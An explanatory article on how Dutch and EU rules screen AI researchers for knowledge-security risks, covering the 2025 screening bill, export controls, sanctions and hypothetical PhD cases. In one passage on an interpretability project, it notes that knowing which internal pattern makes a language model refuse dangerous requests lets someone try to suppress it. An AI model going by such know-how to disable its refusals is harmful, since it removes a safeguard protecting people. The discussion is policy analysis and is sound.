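# Security screening of AI researchers at European universities and its effects

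## What research security screening is and why it reached AI

Research security screening means checking a person's background and ties before giving them access to research that a foreign state might misuse. It can apply to professors, postdocs, PhD candidates, master's students and equipment technicians. European universities do much of this screening themselves, under their own policies, and some governments do part of it or have considered taking it over. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the fields covered, along with quantum research, biotechnology and missile technology.

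The Netherlands supplies much of the public record because its government has set out its reasoning in a bill, threat assessments and letters to parliament. In June 2026 the education minister, Rianne Letschert, acknowledged in *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) a finding by the broadcaster NOS that hundreds of collaborations and job applications had fallen through on the advice of universities' own security teams.

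Research security screening differs from a security clearance, which people need when they handle secret information or hold a post from which they could harm national security. The Dutch civilian intelligence service counted 85,637 clearance decisions in its annual report for 2025, more than a third of them for civil aviation (AIVD, 2026). University labs rarely hold state secrets, and their members intend to publish most of what they find. The concern in screening them is what someone learns while doing the research and where they take that knowledge.

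### Who checks, and at what moment

Security checks can fit into the usual process for hiring researchers in European AI groups. In the Netherlands, Germany and the Nordic countries, a PhD candidate is usually an employee. A professor wins a grant and advertises a position online in English. A small committee reads the applications, interviews a handful of candidates, often by video, and picks one. The personnel department then draws up a contract, typically for four years in the Netherlands. A candidate from outside the EU also needs a residence permit. On the first working day, the new employee gets a door pass and an account on the computing cluster. Postdocs are hired the same way on shorter contracts, commonly for a single project.

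Some candidates arrive with a scholarship from their own government instead of applying for a vacancy. The China Scholarship Council, a Chinese state body, awards such scholarships. The university supervises these candidates but pays them no salary, which appeals to departments because they gain a researcher at little cost.

A selection committee judges whether a candidate can do the research. Security screening adds two questions that the committee has no particular reason to ask: who paid for the candidate's last degree, and whether the university that awarded it belongs to a military. Screening can happen at almost any step. A university can check for military affiliations when the application arrives, or withhold the contract until its security advisers have read the file. A visa office can consider the same facts when it decides whether to let the candidate into the country. A ministry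 can require its approval before the researcher enters a particular lab or opens a particular dataset.

Intelligence services mostly have an indirect role. In the Netherlands, they contribute to the advice that universities can get from the National Contact Point for Knowledge Security, a government desk. The university then makes the decision.

The Dutch government's 2025 bill, the *Wet screening kennisveiligheid* (Knowledge Security Screening Act), would have moved that decision to the state. Anyone who planned to do research, teach, study or give technical support with access to sensitive technology would have had to apply to the education minister for a declaration of no objection. The university could not have given them access until the minister issued it, so a candidate could have won a position and still been unable to start. The government dropped this broad plan in June 2026 and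 is studying a narrower one.

### Three separate concerns

"Research security" is the usual term in the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Dutch say *kennisveiligheid*, knowledge security, and mean the same thing. Dutch institutions and the national government spelled out the meaning together in a non-binding list of risk indicators, *Indicatoren voor Risico-inschatting Internationale Samenwerkingen Kennisveiligheid* (2025). On their definition, knowledge security means anticipating and managing the following risks:

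- **Unwanted transfer:** sensitive knowledge or technology reaches another state in a way that can affect national security or the scientific position of the institution.
- **Malign influence:** a foreign state uses research and teaching to spread disinformation, or drives students and researchers to censor themselves.
- **Ethical misuse:** a state uses knowledge to violate or undermine Dutch and European values and the treaties in force.

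Each of these can occur without the others. An engineer who takes work on missile guidance home to a military institute is a case of transfer. A student who keeps quiet in a seminar for fear of what officials at home might do to relatives is a case of influence without any transfer of technology. A group that shares face-recognition data with a partner whose government tracks a minority has an ethical problem even if the data have no military value.

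Screening of persons deals mainly with unwanted transfer, the only risk mentioned in the full title of the Dutch bill. Screening does much less about influence, where the foreign researcher is often the victim. Ethical misuse usually depends on what a partner organisation does with the results, and checking one employee will not establish that. So even solid evidence that a government pressures its students abroad is a reason to keep those students out of a lab only if the pressure is likely to make them hand something over.

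### The threat as the Dutch services describe it

The fullest public statement of the threat is *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025* (2025), the Dutch Threat Assessment State Actors, by AIVD, MIVD (the military intelligence service) and NCTV (the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security). The agencies write that China has for years been the greatest threat to Dutch knowledge security. They also write that people and institutions with ties to the Chinese military-industrial complex keep approaching Dutch institutions for joint research on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, and they give AI as an example.

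States often acquire knowledge openly and legally, through joint publications, talent recruitment, scholarships and company takeovers. They also acquire it illegally, through espionage, disguised investments and evasion of export restrictions. A scholarship can oblige its holder to return home after the degree, which raises the chance that the knowledge ends up with the government that paid. According to AIVD, states turn more to covert means as the Netherlands and the EU get better at shielding knowledge from legal but unwelcome acquisition.

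Both services repeated the warning in their annual reports of April 2026. According to AIVD, China develops much of its knowledge itself, but also recruits Western researchers and sends students and researchers to the West to learn things they can apply at home, including to modernise China's armed forces. MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026) lists AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as technologies that China prioritises as a source of military advantage.

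The services base their case for looking at individuals largely on Chinese law. MIVD writes that all Chinese citizens, companies and organisations have a legal duty to cooperate with intelligence activities. AIVD adds that the law reaches beyond China's borders, so the state can use it to pressure Chinese people living abroad. Both services describe what the Chinese state can demand, but neither says how often it makes such demands of researchers at Dutch universities. The Jerusalem Post reported that China denies acting illegally.

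AIVD says that the Chinese threat both broadened and deepened in 2025. It broadened as China continued to pursue advanced knowledge and used economic dependencies as leverage. It deepened through hacking. The Chinese cyber programme is so large and advanced that the Netherlands and its allies probably detect and repel only a small part of the attacks in time, and screening job applicants does not address the attacks they miss.

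Russian intelligence officers use non-diplomatic covers, such as scientist or journalist, and AIVD, MIVD and NCTV expect these covers to remain available after Western countries expelled hundreds of officers. Russia also buys computer parts, drones and chips through front companies and third countries. Iran uses covert procurement networks, knowledge institutions, students and researchers, mainly to acquire goods and knowledge for its ballistic missiles. Sanctions law already forbids universities from passing certain knowledge to either country. AI comes up mostly in connection with China.

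The services disclose few cases. The most directly relevant to universities involves a Chinese scientist who took a doctorate at a Dutch technical university in 2021 with research on hypersonic aircraft, which has uses in spaceflight and in hypersonic weapons. The scientist had studied at the Air Force Engineering University, part of the People's Liberation Army, and returned to a permanent post there after the doctorate. AIVD, MIVD and NCTV describe no theft or deception. A check of the candidate's earlier education would presumably have raised concern, which makes this a very strong argument for screening.

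They also report a larger figure, more than ninety "Chinese (military) scientists" who gained knowledge at Dutch institutions between 2012 and 2022. The brackets, which are in the original, leave it unclear how many of the ninety belonged to the armed forces. There is also no total for Chinese researchers in the same decade to compare the figure with. In another case, prosecutors accused a Russian engineer of stealing microchip manuals from the chip-machine maker ASML and sharing them by email, chat and online files. In 2022 AIVD also stopped a Russian intelligence officer who was trying to become an intern at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, but none of these cases is about AI.

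The number of other cases is not public. A secret document from ministers sets out which countries and themes the services investigate, although the services publish their research priorities in a yearly letter. AIVD reports that it and MIVD disrupted "a number of" unwanted attempts to acquire knowledge or technology in 2025, but does not say how many, who made them or where. It shares some threat information in publications and some in state-secret documents. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a rate, or tell whether AI is missing from the disclosed cases because nothing happened or because the services kept it secret. It seems reasonable to conclude that the interest in AI is well documented but the losses are unknown.

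According to the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, since 15 May 2025 Dutch law has made it a crime to leak sensitive information, or to act on behalf of a foreign government, where this can seriously harm Dutch interests. The information need not be a state secret, which matters for universities because their sensitive knowledge almost never is one.

### Why AI is hard to fence off

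AIVD found in 2025 that high-tech companies and leading knowledge institutions were often adequately or well aware of the threat, but struggled to say what exactly was at risk. The intelligence services can describe who is after knowledge, but each institution has to identify which knowledge matters. Institutions that cannot do this sometimes fall back on broad measures that are unrealistic in cost and feasibility.

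Screening is harder in AI than in most fields, partly because AI is general-purpose. A method for detecting tumours in scans can, with different training data, detect vehicles in drone images, and a PhD candidate who improves the method may have neither use in mind. Under the Dutch indicators, institutions should ask whether a project aims at military, police or intelligence applications, and whether its results could be widely used in vital infrastructure. The military question is fairly easy to answer for a hypersonic engine, but for a better way of training neural networks the answer to both questions is "possibly", as it would be for many other projects in the same department.

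Much AI research is also already public. Researchers routinely post their papers online before a journal or conference accepts them, frequently with the code and sometimes with the trained model. The same indicators include whether a technology is already openly accessible. Much academic AI is, or will be within months, so someone kept out of a research group can still read its papers.

The papers leave out know-how, such as which data to throw away, why a training run collapsed, and which published trick does not work. People learn this by working next to someone who has it, and they take it to their next job. Officials call it intangible technology transfer when controlled know-how passes through files, teaching, conversation or joint work instead of goods. A customs officer can stop a machine at the border but not two years of experience in training large models, which is the best reason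 for screening the person beforehand.

The same feature makes AI work hard to separate from the rest of a university. Under the 2025 bill, a university could designate a department or course as sensitive only if the technology there was accessible exclusively to the people who worked or studied in it. A locked clean room fits that condition, but AI methods are used in the hospital, the linguistics department and the business school, by people who share code and computing clusters. Some AI work can still be kept behind a login, such as an unpublished model, a dataset from a defence partner or the software for a military drone. Checking people before they get access to it is about as practical as in a chip lab.

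It is also less clear in AI than in some other fields how much China could gain from a Dutch research group. AIVD cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system that matched the most advanced Western programs although its makers used less advanced chips, to show that a country lagging in one technology can still achieve remarkable results. But a country that can build such a system has less to learn from a European PhD project in machine learning than from a firm whose machines it cannot copy. It may still want particular things, such as a specialised dataset or a military application.

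Screening also reached AI because of who applies for PhD positions. AI groups in Europe recruit outside the EU because they have few local candidates. A European graduate with a good master's degree in machine learning can usually earn more in industry than on a PhD salary. Many of the people who do want the positions trained in Asia or the Middle East. Under the Dutch indicators, institutions are to look specifically at affiliations in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and engineers and computer scientists from China and Iran have long come to Europe for their doctorates. A professor who advertises a machine learning position will often receive applications from both countries. Most of these applicants have an ordinary civilian degree and no connection to any intelligence service, and someone at the university has to decide which of them to look at more closely.

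## How export-control and sanctions law applies to AI knowledge

Before a university applies its own policies to an applicant, it must comply with two bodies of EU law. Export-control law covers goods, software and know-how that leave the EU. Sanctions law covers dealings with particular countries and people, and it can apply to teaching inside the EU, such as a supervisor teaching a PhD candidate in Delft. Both rely on lists of technologies, and machine learning as such is not on them. An AI project usually comes under these laws because of the hardware it concerns or the machine it is meant to control, so most AI research falls outside them.

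### The control list

The EU Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) requires a licence to export from the EU any dual-use item listed in a long annex. A much shorter annex lists more sensitive items that need a licence even when they move between member states. The fullest guidance for universities is the non-binding *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700*.

Every listed item has a code. Drones are under 9A012, where 9 stands for aerospace and propulsion and A for complete systems and components. The 012 shows that the entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. In other codes, D stands for software and E for technology. Each entry sets technical thresholds, and a drone that meets them is on the list whether it is meant for spraying crops or finding targets. The researcher's motives and funding matter only later, when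 the authority considers who will use the item and for what, and decides whether to grant the licence.

The guidance's overview of research areas lists only hardware under AI and machine learning: neural network integrated circuits, neural computers and electronic components. The EU has since added a "500-series" of controls, introduced in November 2025, that exist only at EU level. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* lists advanced computing among the fields they cover. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the update included risks that EU member states wanted to address but on which the international groups could not agree unanimously.

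The current list took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master*, by the trade-software company AEB, reports that the list now covers more integrated circuits and more chip-making equipment. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes some of the new items as advanced computing circuits and electronic assemblies. None of the additions that AEB summarises is a learning algorithm, a trained model or a benchmark.

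A researcher who invents a better training method, builds a translation model or studies why networks fail on unfamiliar images is not working on a listed item, but the application can change that. In its overview, the European Commission mentions drones, underwater vessels, source code for some acoustic data processing, internet surveillance systems and tools that generate or deliver intrusion software. A group that trains a network to recognise submarines in sonar recordings has to read the acoustic entries closely, while one that uses the same kind of network on birdsong probably has nothing to check.

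### When know-how counts as technology

"Technology" on the list means specific information that someone needs to develop, produce or use listed goods. It can be a document, instruction or training. Outside the nuclear category, the controls cover only "required" technology, which means the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the performance level on the list.

The guidance illustrates this with a chip that converts analogue signals to digital ones, which is listed if it has a resolution of at least 16 bits and takes more than 65 million samples per second. A document that explains how to reach that speed, but not that resolution, does not contain controlled technology. Few whole papers meet such a test, although a subsection might. Machine-learning papers mostly report measures such as accuracy on a test set, which is not a performance level for any listed good.

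The Regulation also covers intangible technology transfer. Emailing a file with controlled technology to someone outside the EU is an export, and so is explaining its contents by telephone, putting it on a server that people outside the EU can open, or carrying it abroad on a laptop. The exporter can be the university or the individual researcher. An employee at a conference abroad who logs in to controlled files stored back home generally needs a licence before travelling, though some member states consider only whether anyone else gets access.

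### The exemptions for research and public information

Two exemptions matter to academics. Both apply only to technology or software on the list, so researchers whose work is not listed do not need them.

The first exemption is for basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". The European Commission suggests judging this by technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9 that describes how mature a technology is. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally qualify, levels 3 and 4 need a case-by-case assessment, and anything higher does not qualify. Industry funding counts against the exemption, especially if the company may review publications or claim the results.

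The exemption for basic research covers technology but not software, which is awkward for AI research because much of its output is code. A paper about a controlled method could qualify for the exemption while the accompanying code does not.

The second exemption covers technology and software already in the public domain, meaning that anyone can obtain it and there are no restrictions on passing it on. Open-source software that is already online therefore qualifies. Material can also qualify if it requires a fee or registration, as long as everyone can pay or register. It is not in the public domain if the owner decides on each request individually, as when a group releases a dataset only to approved applicants.

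Someone who puts controlled technology online for the first time is exporting it and needs a licence, and this can apply to a master's or PhD thesis. An AI group that plans to release all its work therefore still has to check it for controlled technology first. The guidance suggests changing or omitting the controlled passage, or restricting access to it, before applying for a licence. Once the material is public, other researchers can use it freely, even if the person who released it broke the law.

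### The catch-all clause for unlisted items

Under Article 4 of the Regulation, the national authority can require a licence even for an unlisted item if it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military equipment. A researcher who knows or suspects such a use must stop the export and inform the authority. In practice the clause mostly concerns items that fall just short of a listing threshold, but it could cover an ordinary image-recognition model if the recipient designs missiles.

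The clause is less clear for China, the country that most worries the Dutch services. The Regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a formal decision of the EU Council, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration by its leaders, so it is open to dispute whether a Chinese military use triggers the clause. There is no such doubt for Iran, North Korea, Russia and Belarus.

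Article 5 adds a similar rule for unlisted cyber-surveillance tools that a government could use for repression, which might include an AI system for sifting intercepted messages. Member states can also put other items on their own control lists for reasons of public security or human rights. Other member states may then require a licence for those items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. Some national rules also cover know-how. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) cites a Flemish decree of December 2025 that regulates technical assistance as well as exports.

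### When hiring a foreign researcher is an export

Hiring a foreign national to work inside the EU is not an export. The European Commission gives the example of a visiting researcher who gets access to controlled technology on a European campus. The university needs no export licence because the technology has not left the EU. American law treats the same situation as a "deemed export".

The export happens when the researcher goes home with the technology or keeps access to it from there. The last person inside the EU who decides on the transfer must obtain a licence beforehand. That person may be the researcher, although a visitor often needs a representative established in the EU to apply. Exporting the technology without a licence breaks the law regardless of who should have applied. For a PhD candidate, the export may come four years after the hiring decision, when the university has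 little control over the person.

However, the Regulation also provides for licences for technical assistance to residents of non-EU countries who are temporarily in the EU, if the assistance concerns listed items that may be for one of the weapons uses in the catch-all clause. This provision applies more clearly to a professor on a three-month visit than to an employee who has moved to the Netherlands for four years. The Commission includes hiring staff and receiving visitors in its advice on screening procedures, but notes that these checks mostly relate to sanctions.

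### Bans on technical assistance

A person can break sanctions law without anything crossing a border. EU sanctions on Iran, North Korea, Russia and Belarus forbid directly or indirectly providing technical assistance related to certain goods and technology. Explaining controlled technology to someone in a Dutch lab can count as technical assistance.

The bans apply to different people. Those on Russia and Belarus cover assistance to anyone in either country or for use there. The Iran regulation covers assistance for use in Iran and assistance to an "Iranian person", which for individuals means someone who is in Iran or resident there. An Iranian passport alone therefore does not trigger the ban. But if a candidate in Eindhoven plans to take what they learn to an institute in Tehran, the university may be assisting Iran indirectly. Nationality matters more for North Korea. A 2016 UN Security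 Council resolution requires states to prevent specialised teaching of North Korean nationals in subjects that could help the country's nuclear and missile programmes, including advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences.

The rules on Iran became much stricter in September 2025, when the UN's nuclear-related sanctions returned and the EU restored its own. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/759* (2026) updated the annexes. The ban now covers the entire EU dual-use list, except for some encryption products for public telecommunications and internet services. A second annex adds items just outside the list's parameters. Because the main annex refers to the dual-use list instead of copying it, the chips added in November 2026 are presumably banned too.

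Exporters can apply for a licence to send listed technology to most countries, but exports of it to Iran are prohibited by default. The exemptions for basic research and public information still apply to technology, so a good deal of academic work remains possible.

Sanctions can also name individuals. EU law then forbids making money or other economic resources available to them, which would include a salary. Universities have to check for this in every subject, including history.

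### Dutch enhanced supervision

Sanctions bind universities directly, and the fiscal police can investigate a university that misjudges a case. Since 2019 the Dutch government has done part of the checking itself under a scheme called enhanced supervision (*verscherpt toezicht*). A government taskforce examines in advance whether giving a person access would risk forbidden technical assistance. The scheme first covered Iran and North Korea. Russia was added in August 2024, and Belarus was added later.

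The screening requirement applies to designated departments, not whole universities. *Fifteen rejections due to risk of leaking sensitive information*, an article in TU Delft's newspaper Delta, gives nuclear physics and missile technology as examples of the subjects covered. The addition of Russia did not widen the range of subjects. If a department is designated, the university must submit an application for every student, researcher and other staff member there, whatever their nationality.

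For North Korea and Russia, the taskforce makes a binding decision, and the university may not admit someone who is refused an exemption. For Iran, it gives advice and the university decides. In June 2025 the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap said this was because there was no knowledge embargo on Iran, but the EU restored its sanctions three months later. The Dutch government's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid*, a letter to parliament of June 2026, includes Iran in the scheme but does not make clear whether the taskforce's answer on Iran is now binding.

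The education minister reported the results to parliament in the letter of June 2025. Of the 2,019 applications between 2019 and 2024, two did not lead to an exemption, either because they were refused or for another reason. In thirteen others, all under the Iran rules, the taskforce advised the university that the risk was elevated. The average waiting time fell from 5.2 weeks in 2020 to 2.8 weeks in 2024. The minister's two letters of June 2026 contain no newer case figures.

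Delta counts all fifteen as rejections, but the thirteen warnings left the decision to the universities, and the minister did not say how many of those people the universities admitted. The fifteen make up about 0.7% of applications. That total includes everyone in the designated departments, most of whom may have no tie to a sanctioned country, so 0.7% is not the rate for Iranians or Russians. It also leaves out anyone whom a university turned down before submitting an application. The figures show that the scheme rarely blocks people who reach the taskforce, but not how many risky applicants there were.

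Under the *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*, the minister's screening decision would have included any exemption that sanctions law required. The broad plan is gone, but enhanced supervision continues under the Sanctions Act 1977. Its main weakness seems to be a shortage of expertise. The Dutch government says experience with the scheme has shown how much depends on people who understand both the latest technology and the security risks, and that these people are scarce and scattered across organisations. Universities find the sanctions rules very complex and have asked for clearer explanations. In the Dutch government's *Aanpak Kennisveiligheid* (2026), a second letter of the same date, the minister promised to strengthen the Contact Point's knowledge of sanctions and export law.

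### One applicant and two PhD projects

Suppose an Iranian citizen in Tehran, with a civilian master's degree, applies to a Dutch university for a PhD on reinforcement learning for drone control. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. The candidate is not individually sanctioned, and the university would pay the salary.

The university first has to establish which drones the project is about. Entry 9A012 of the control list has long covered drones built to fly out of the operator's sight for an hour or more, or for half an hour if they can also take off and fly stably in strong gusts. A small indoor quadcopter with a twenty-minute battery is not on the list. A method for controlling its flight is probably not controlled technology either, unless the method is also what makes a listed drone perform as it does. A project on stability in strong wind is harder to classify,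 because such stability is part of the threshold.

If the method does count as controlled technology, it may still be exempt as basic research if it is at an early enough stage. Theory and early simulation would probably qualify. A controller tested in the lab may or may not qualify, depending on the case, and one that works on a full-size drone outdoors is too advanced. The exemption does not cover the code, which needs separate attention.

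A supervisor who explains controlled technology by video call while a candidate waits in Iran for a visa, which often takes months, is exporting it. It is also an export if the candidate later opens controlled files during a family visit to Iran. Signing the contract and working in the Dutch lab are not exports. The catch-all clause could apply even to a controller that is not on the control list, if a co-author in Iran worked for a drone manufacturer that supplies the armed forces.

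While the candidate is in Iran, the sanctions ban on technical assistance applies directly to any listed technology that is not exempt. After the candidate moves to the Netherlands, it depends on whether the knowledge is for use in Iran. An obligation to return to a state employer would be a strong sign that it is. Separate EU sanctions, adopted in 2023 because Iran supplied drones to Russia, also restrict drone components and related assistance.

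Under enhanced supervision, the university has to apply to the taskforce if the candidate would join a designated aerospace group, just as it would for a Dutch candidate. For an ordinary computer science group, the university probably doesn't have to apply, and it has to judge the sanctions risk without the taskforce.

The university can probably hire this candidate to work in simulation or on small drones, if the project stays within those limits. It should not hire the candidate to build a controller for a listed long-range drone if there are signs that the results will go to Iran.

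If the same person applies for a PhD on language-model evaluation, for example to test whether chatbots give false medical advice, the exemptions are not needed because the project contributes nothing to the performance of any listed good. This is true even if the tests run on a cluster of listed chips, because the candidate does not learn how to design or manufacture the chips, and the chips stay where they are. The Iran ban on technical assistance does not apply without listed goods or technology, and a language-technology group is unlikely to be a designated department. The catch-all clause could still apply, but only if the project had a military partner or something similar.

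Some evaluations are more likely to involve items on the control list. Testing whether a model can break into computers may require building tools that generate intrusion software, and testing whether it can help with nuclear or chemical weapons may require technical details that are not public. The controls on intrusion-software technology have an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, but it does not clearly cover every such test. For the medical project, the university needs no licence or exemption, although its own security team may still object.

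## Deciding which AI research counts as sensitive

A PhD project on whether chatbots give false medical advice falls outside export-control and sanctions law, but it could have been subject to state screening under a 2025 Dutch bill, the *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*. The bill listed research fields, including machine learning, rather than goods, as the EU control list does. The narrower version now under study would still have to distinguish sensitive AI research from other AI research.

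### From a field to a vacancy

Annex 2 of the bill names 21 technology areas, from hypersonics to simulation, and divides each into subfields. Working in a listed field would not by itself have required anyone to be screened. The university would first have had to test its research against the criteria in Article 5, then designate the "units" where people could come into contact with sensitive technology. Anyone due to start in such a unit, with access to that technology, would have needed the minister's approval.

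A unit could be a department, a lab, a master's course or a single project. The professor in charge would assess it, and a security officer would check the reasoning. The government wanted units to be as small as possible, but a small unit has to be closed off, for example with its own door passes and restricted user accounts. If the university could not separate a sensitive project from the work around it, the screening duty would have applied to the whole team or lab.

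If twelve researchers share an office floor and a computing cluster, and one of them works on military drones, the group's next recruit needs screening unless the university can restrict access to the drone project. This applies even if the recruit will only predict crop yields. Most bachelor's students would have been exempt, because the government assumed that their course material was neither new nor restricted.

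### The seven AI entries

Annex 2 has seven entries under AI. The last part of the memorandum accompanying the bill describes each and gives examples of use.

| Entry | What it covers | Sensitive uses in the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Systems that learn patterns from data | None named as such; the examples include medical image analysis and recommendation systems |
| Deep learning | Machine learning with many-layered neural networks | Automatic target recognition, finding weaknesses in computer infrastructure, designing biological or chemical weapons |
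| General-purpose AI | Models that can do a wide range of tasks | Creating weapons |
| Generative AI | Models that produce new text, images or other data | Disinformation and deepfakes |
| Natural language processing | Programs that interpret and generate text | Finding patterns in large volumes of text for intelligence services |
| Reinforcement learning | Systems that learn by trial and error to make a series of decisions | Military use of drones and other autonomous systems |
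| Expert systems | Programs that apply rules taken from human experts and do not learn | Tactical advice to military commanders |

The memorandum places five of these seven entries within machine learning, which leaves two distinct fields, machine learning and expert systems. Together they cover nearly everything a current AI department does. Other parts of Annex 2 also cover AI work, such as predictive analytics, high-performance computing and robot swarms.

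According to the government's memorandum, whether AI is sensitive depends on the knowledge or data used to train a model, or on the tasks the system carries out. This explanation fits poorly with a list of methods such as Annex 2, which includes deep learning whether a hospital or an army uses it. Such cases have to be distinguished under Article 5.

### The Article 5 test

Under Article 5 of the *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*, a listed technology would have counted as sensitive only if both of the following were true:

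- The research is not basic research, meaning experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge about the fundamental causes of phenomena or observable facts, with no specific application in view.
- The technology has a broad range of uses in vital processes or in processes that touch on national security, or it can be essential to the work of the armed forces, criminal investigators, or the intelligence and security services.

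Vital processes are those whose failure would seriously disrupt society, such as the energy supply. Technology covered by certain sanctions bans would automatically have counted as sensitive.

The condition about vital processes and defence applies to the technology, not the individual project. Machine learning has many uses in vital processes, so almost any AI project would have met it. The memorandum allows for a technology to be sensitive only in part, and a university could have decided, based on the setting in which the results would be used, that a project was not high-risk. But the government planned to explain how to judge this in a separate assessment framework, which did not yet exist when it published the bill for consultation. On the text of Article 5 alone, the outcome for an AI project depends mostly on whether it is basic research.

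Export-control law has a similar exemption, and the memorandum uses the same scale of technology readiness. Work at levels 1 and 2 would normally have been exempt, but under the memorandum it could still count as sensitive if a risky application was imaginable. That is a much lower bar than requiring that someone have such an application in view, and one can nearly always imagine a risky application for a general-purpose method. The government could also have removed the exemption for a particular technology by decree.

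Technology that was already public was also to be exempt, so the bill mainly concerned unpublished research. This exemption appears in the memorandum but not in Article 5.

### Three invented projects

Suppose a university has to apply this test to three PhD vacancies.

The first is in learning theory, where the candidate would prove how many examples an algorithm needs before its predictions become reliable. This work is on the list because it is machine learning, but it is exempt because it has no specific application in view. The university would still have had to assess it, because Article 7 waives the assessment only for units where people evidently cannot come into contact with a listed technology. The theorist might need screening anyway if they shared a server with a sensitive project that the university could not close off.

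In the second project, the candidate would use reinforcement learning to make twenty drones search a disaster area together. The project is on the list twice because Annex 2 also includes robot swarms, which the memorandum describes as groups of unmanned vehicles acting together with limited human intervention. It is sensitive because it has a specific application and armed forces could use the same technology. Article 5 has no exception for civilian aims such as rescue work.

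The answer is less clear if the candidate studies only how simulated agents learn to coordinate, with no particular vehicle in mind. A university could reasonably argue that this is basic research into collective behaviour, or that a military use is so easy to imagine that the memorandum's qualification makes it sensitive anyway.

The third project is about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. The candidate would take an openly available language model and look for the internal patterns that make it refuse dangerous requests. Described this way, the project is basic research, since it tries to explain the cause of something observable. But the grant proposal may well add that the results could help developers build better safeguards, because funders like to know how research will be used. The project then has a practical aim and loses the exemption. It easily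 meets the other condition because language models are so widely used.

This research also raises a security concern, because someone who knows which pattern produces the refusals can try to suppress it. Article 5 offers no way to weigh that risk against the value of better safeguards. Whether the candidate needs screening could depend on one paragraph in the grant proposal.

### The case for and against a broad list

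During the public consultation, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) objected in *Consultatie wetsvoorstel screening kennisveiligheid* (2025) that the list is so broad and generic that it covers whole fields still developing. KNAW wanted the government to limit the list to technologies close to application. Otherwise, it argued, the exemption for basic research would be of little use, because almost all research has some specific application that people expect or can imagine in the long run. Every technology on the list might then lead to a high-risk unit.

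KNAW also found it unclear who should apply Article 5. According to the memorandum, a university could not conclude from its assessment that a listed technology was not sensitive, because the bill had already settled that. Yet Article 5 made a listed technology sensitive only under certain conditions, and only the university seemed able to check them.

KNAW had a stake in the bill, which names it among the institutions that would have had to comply, and it had advised against such a law since 2023. It also complained that the memorandum explained how officials had compiled the list but not why each technology was on it. That overlooks the descriptions at the end of the memorandum, although the one for machine learning mentions no threat. KNAW seems to be right about how broadly the list covers AI, since all three invented projects fall under it, including one that consists of mathematical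 proofs.

KNAW also thought the list could miss things, because a fixed list cannot keep up with technology and may make people less alert to whatever is not on it. The government planned to review the list every two years if necessary and to collect urgent signals every six months. It could have added a technology by decree, but removing one from Annex 2 would have required an act of parliament.

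The government chose a wide list after considering referring to the EU's export-control lists, as Dutch law on investment screening does. It rejected that option because those lists mostly describe products, while universities often work at a much earlier stage. It wanted to name the fields in the law itself for legal certainty, and it left universities to narrow the list because they know best what stage their research has reached and what it is for.

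The list began with a confidential inventory that TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, delivered in 2022. Officials then consulted researchers on drafts in two rounds and met AI experts in January 2024. A short list of specific methods would have gone out of date quickly. A broader list makes sense, provided that someone can narrow it down.

### Two other lists

The EU's list is about as broad. The AI entry in the European Commission's *List of 10 critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) includes high-performance computing, cloud and edge computing, data analytics, computer vision, language processing and object recognition. The Commission notes that the technologies it names are not an exhaustive list. In the accompanying recommendation, the Commission counts AI among four areas that are highly likely to present the most sensitive and immediate risks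 of technology leakage.

The list is a starting point for governments to assess risks together. It does not require anyone to get permission to take a job, so its breadth does little harm. Breadth matters much more when a government uses the list to decide who must wait for a ministry's approval before starting work.

Dutch investment screening would use a narrower definition. The government screens investments in and takeovers of companies that work with sensitive technology, and in June 2026 it sent parliament a draft that would add AI. The draft, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Besluit tot wijziging van het Besluit toepassingsbereik sensitieve technologie*, refers to a definition in the EU's planned new regulation on foreign investment. That definition covers technology and know-how for general-purpose AI that is suitable for developing space or defence applications,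 and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's category for the most capable models.

The draft adds AI systems that identify, imitate or track people, in case the EU definition does not already cover them. These include systems that screen people for security risks.

In an earlier draft, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs defined sensitive AI entirely by its use. One of the uses was support for the armed forces, including autonomous navigation and patrols. The ministry removed that part when it adopted the EU definition.

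If the three invented projects were companies, the learning theory company would almost certainly fall outside the 2026 AI entry. The interpretability company would fall under it if its know-how related specifically to a model with systemic risk. The drone company might fall outside it, unless it used a general-purpose model or its drones identified or tracked people or objects. The draft's separate entry on sensors and navigation could still apply to the drone company. The narrower text is therefore easier to apply to a theorist, but it could miss the drone project, which has the most obvious military use.

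According to the draft's explanatory note, the *Nota van toelichting*, the ministry asked TNO to define some of the broad technologies more precisely by looking at their risks and applications, but TNO found no method that worked in practice. The ministry then held sessions with experts from companies, research institutions and government, who suggested some ways to narrow the definitions. Narrowing them further on the basis of evidence was not feasible, so the government made a policy choice that weighed security against the burden on business. According to the note, all the new technology fields together would bring an estimated 1,015 to 1,730 more companies under the law.

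People who tried to define sensitive AI more precisely, with expert help, could not find an objective way to do it. This is fairly strong evidence that carelessness alone does not explain why the university list was so broad.

### Who can judge a project

In the June 2026 letter that ended the broad plan, the Dutch education minister conceded that the bill did not pinpoint where screening was needed. As a result, it could have led to many more screenings than necessary.

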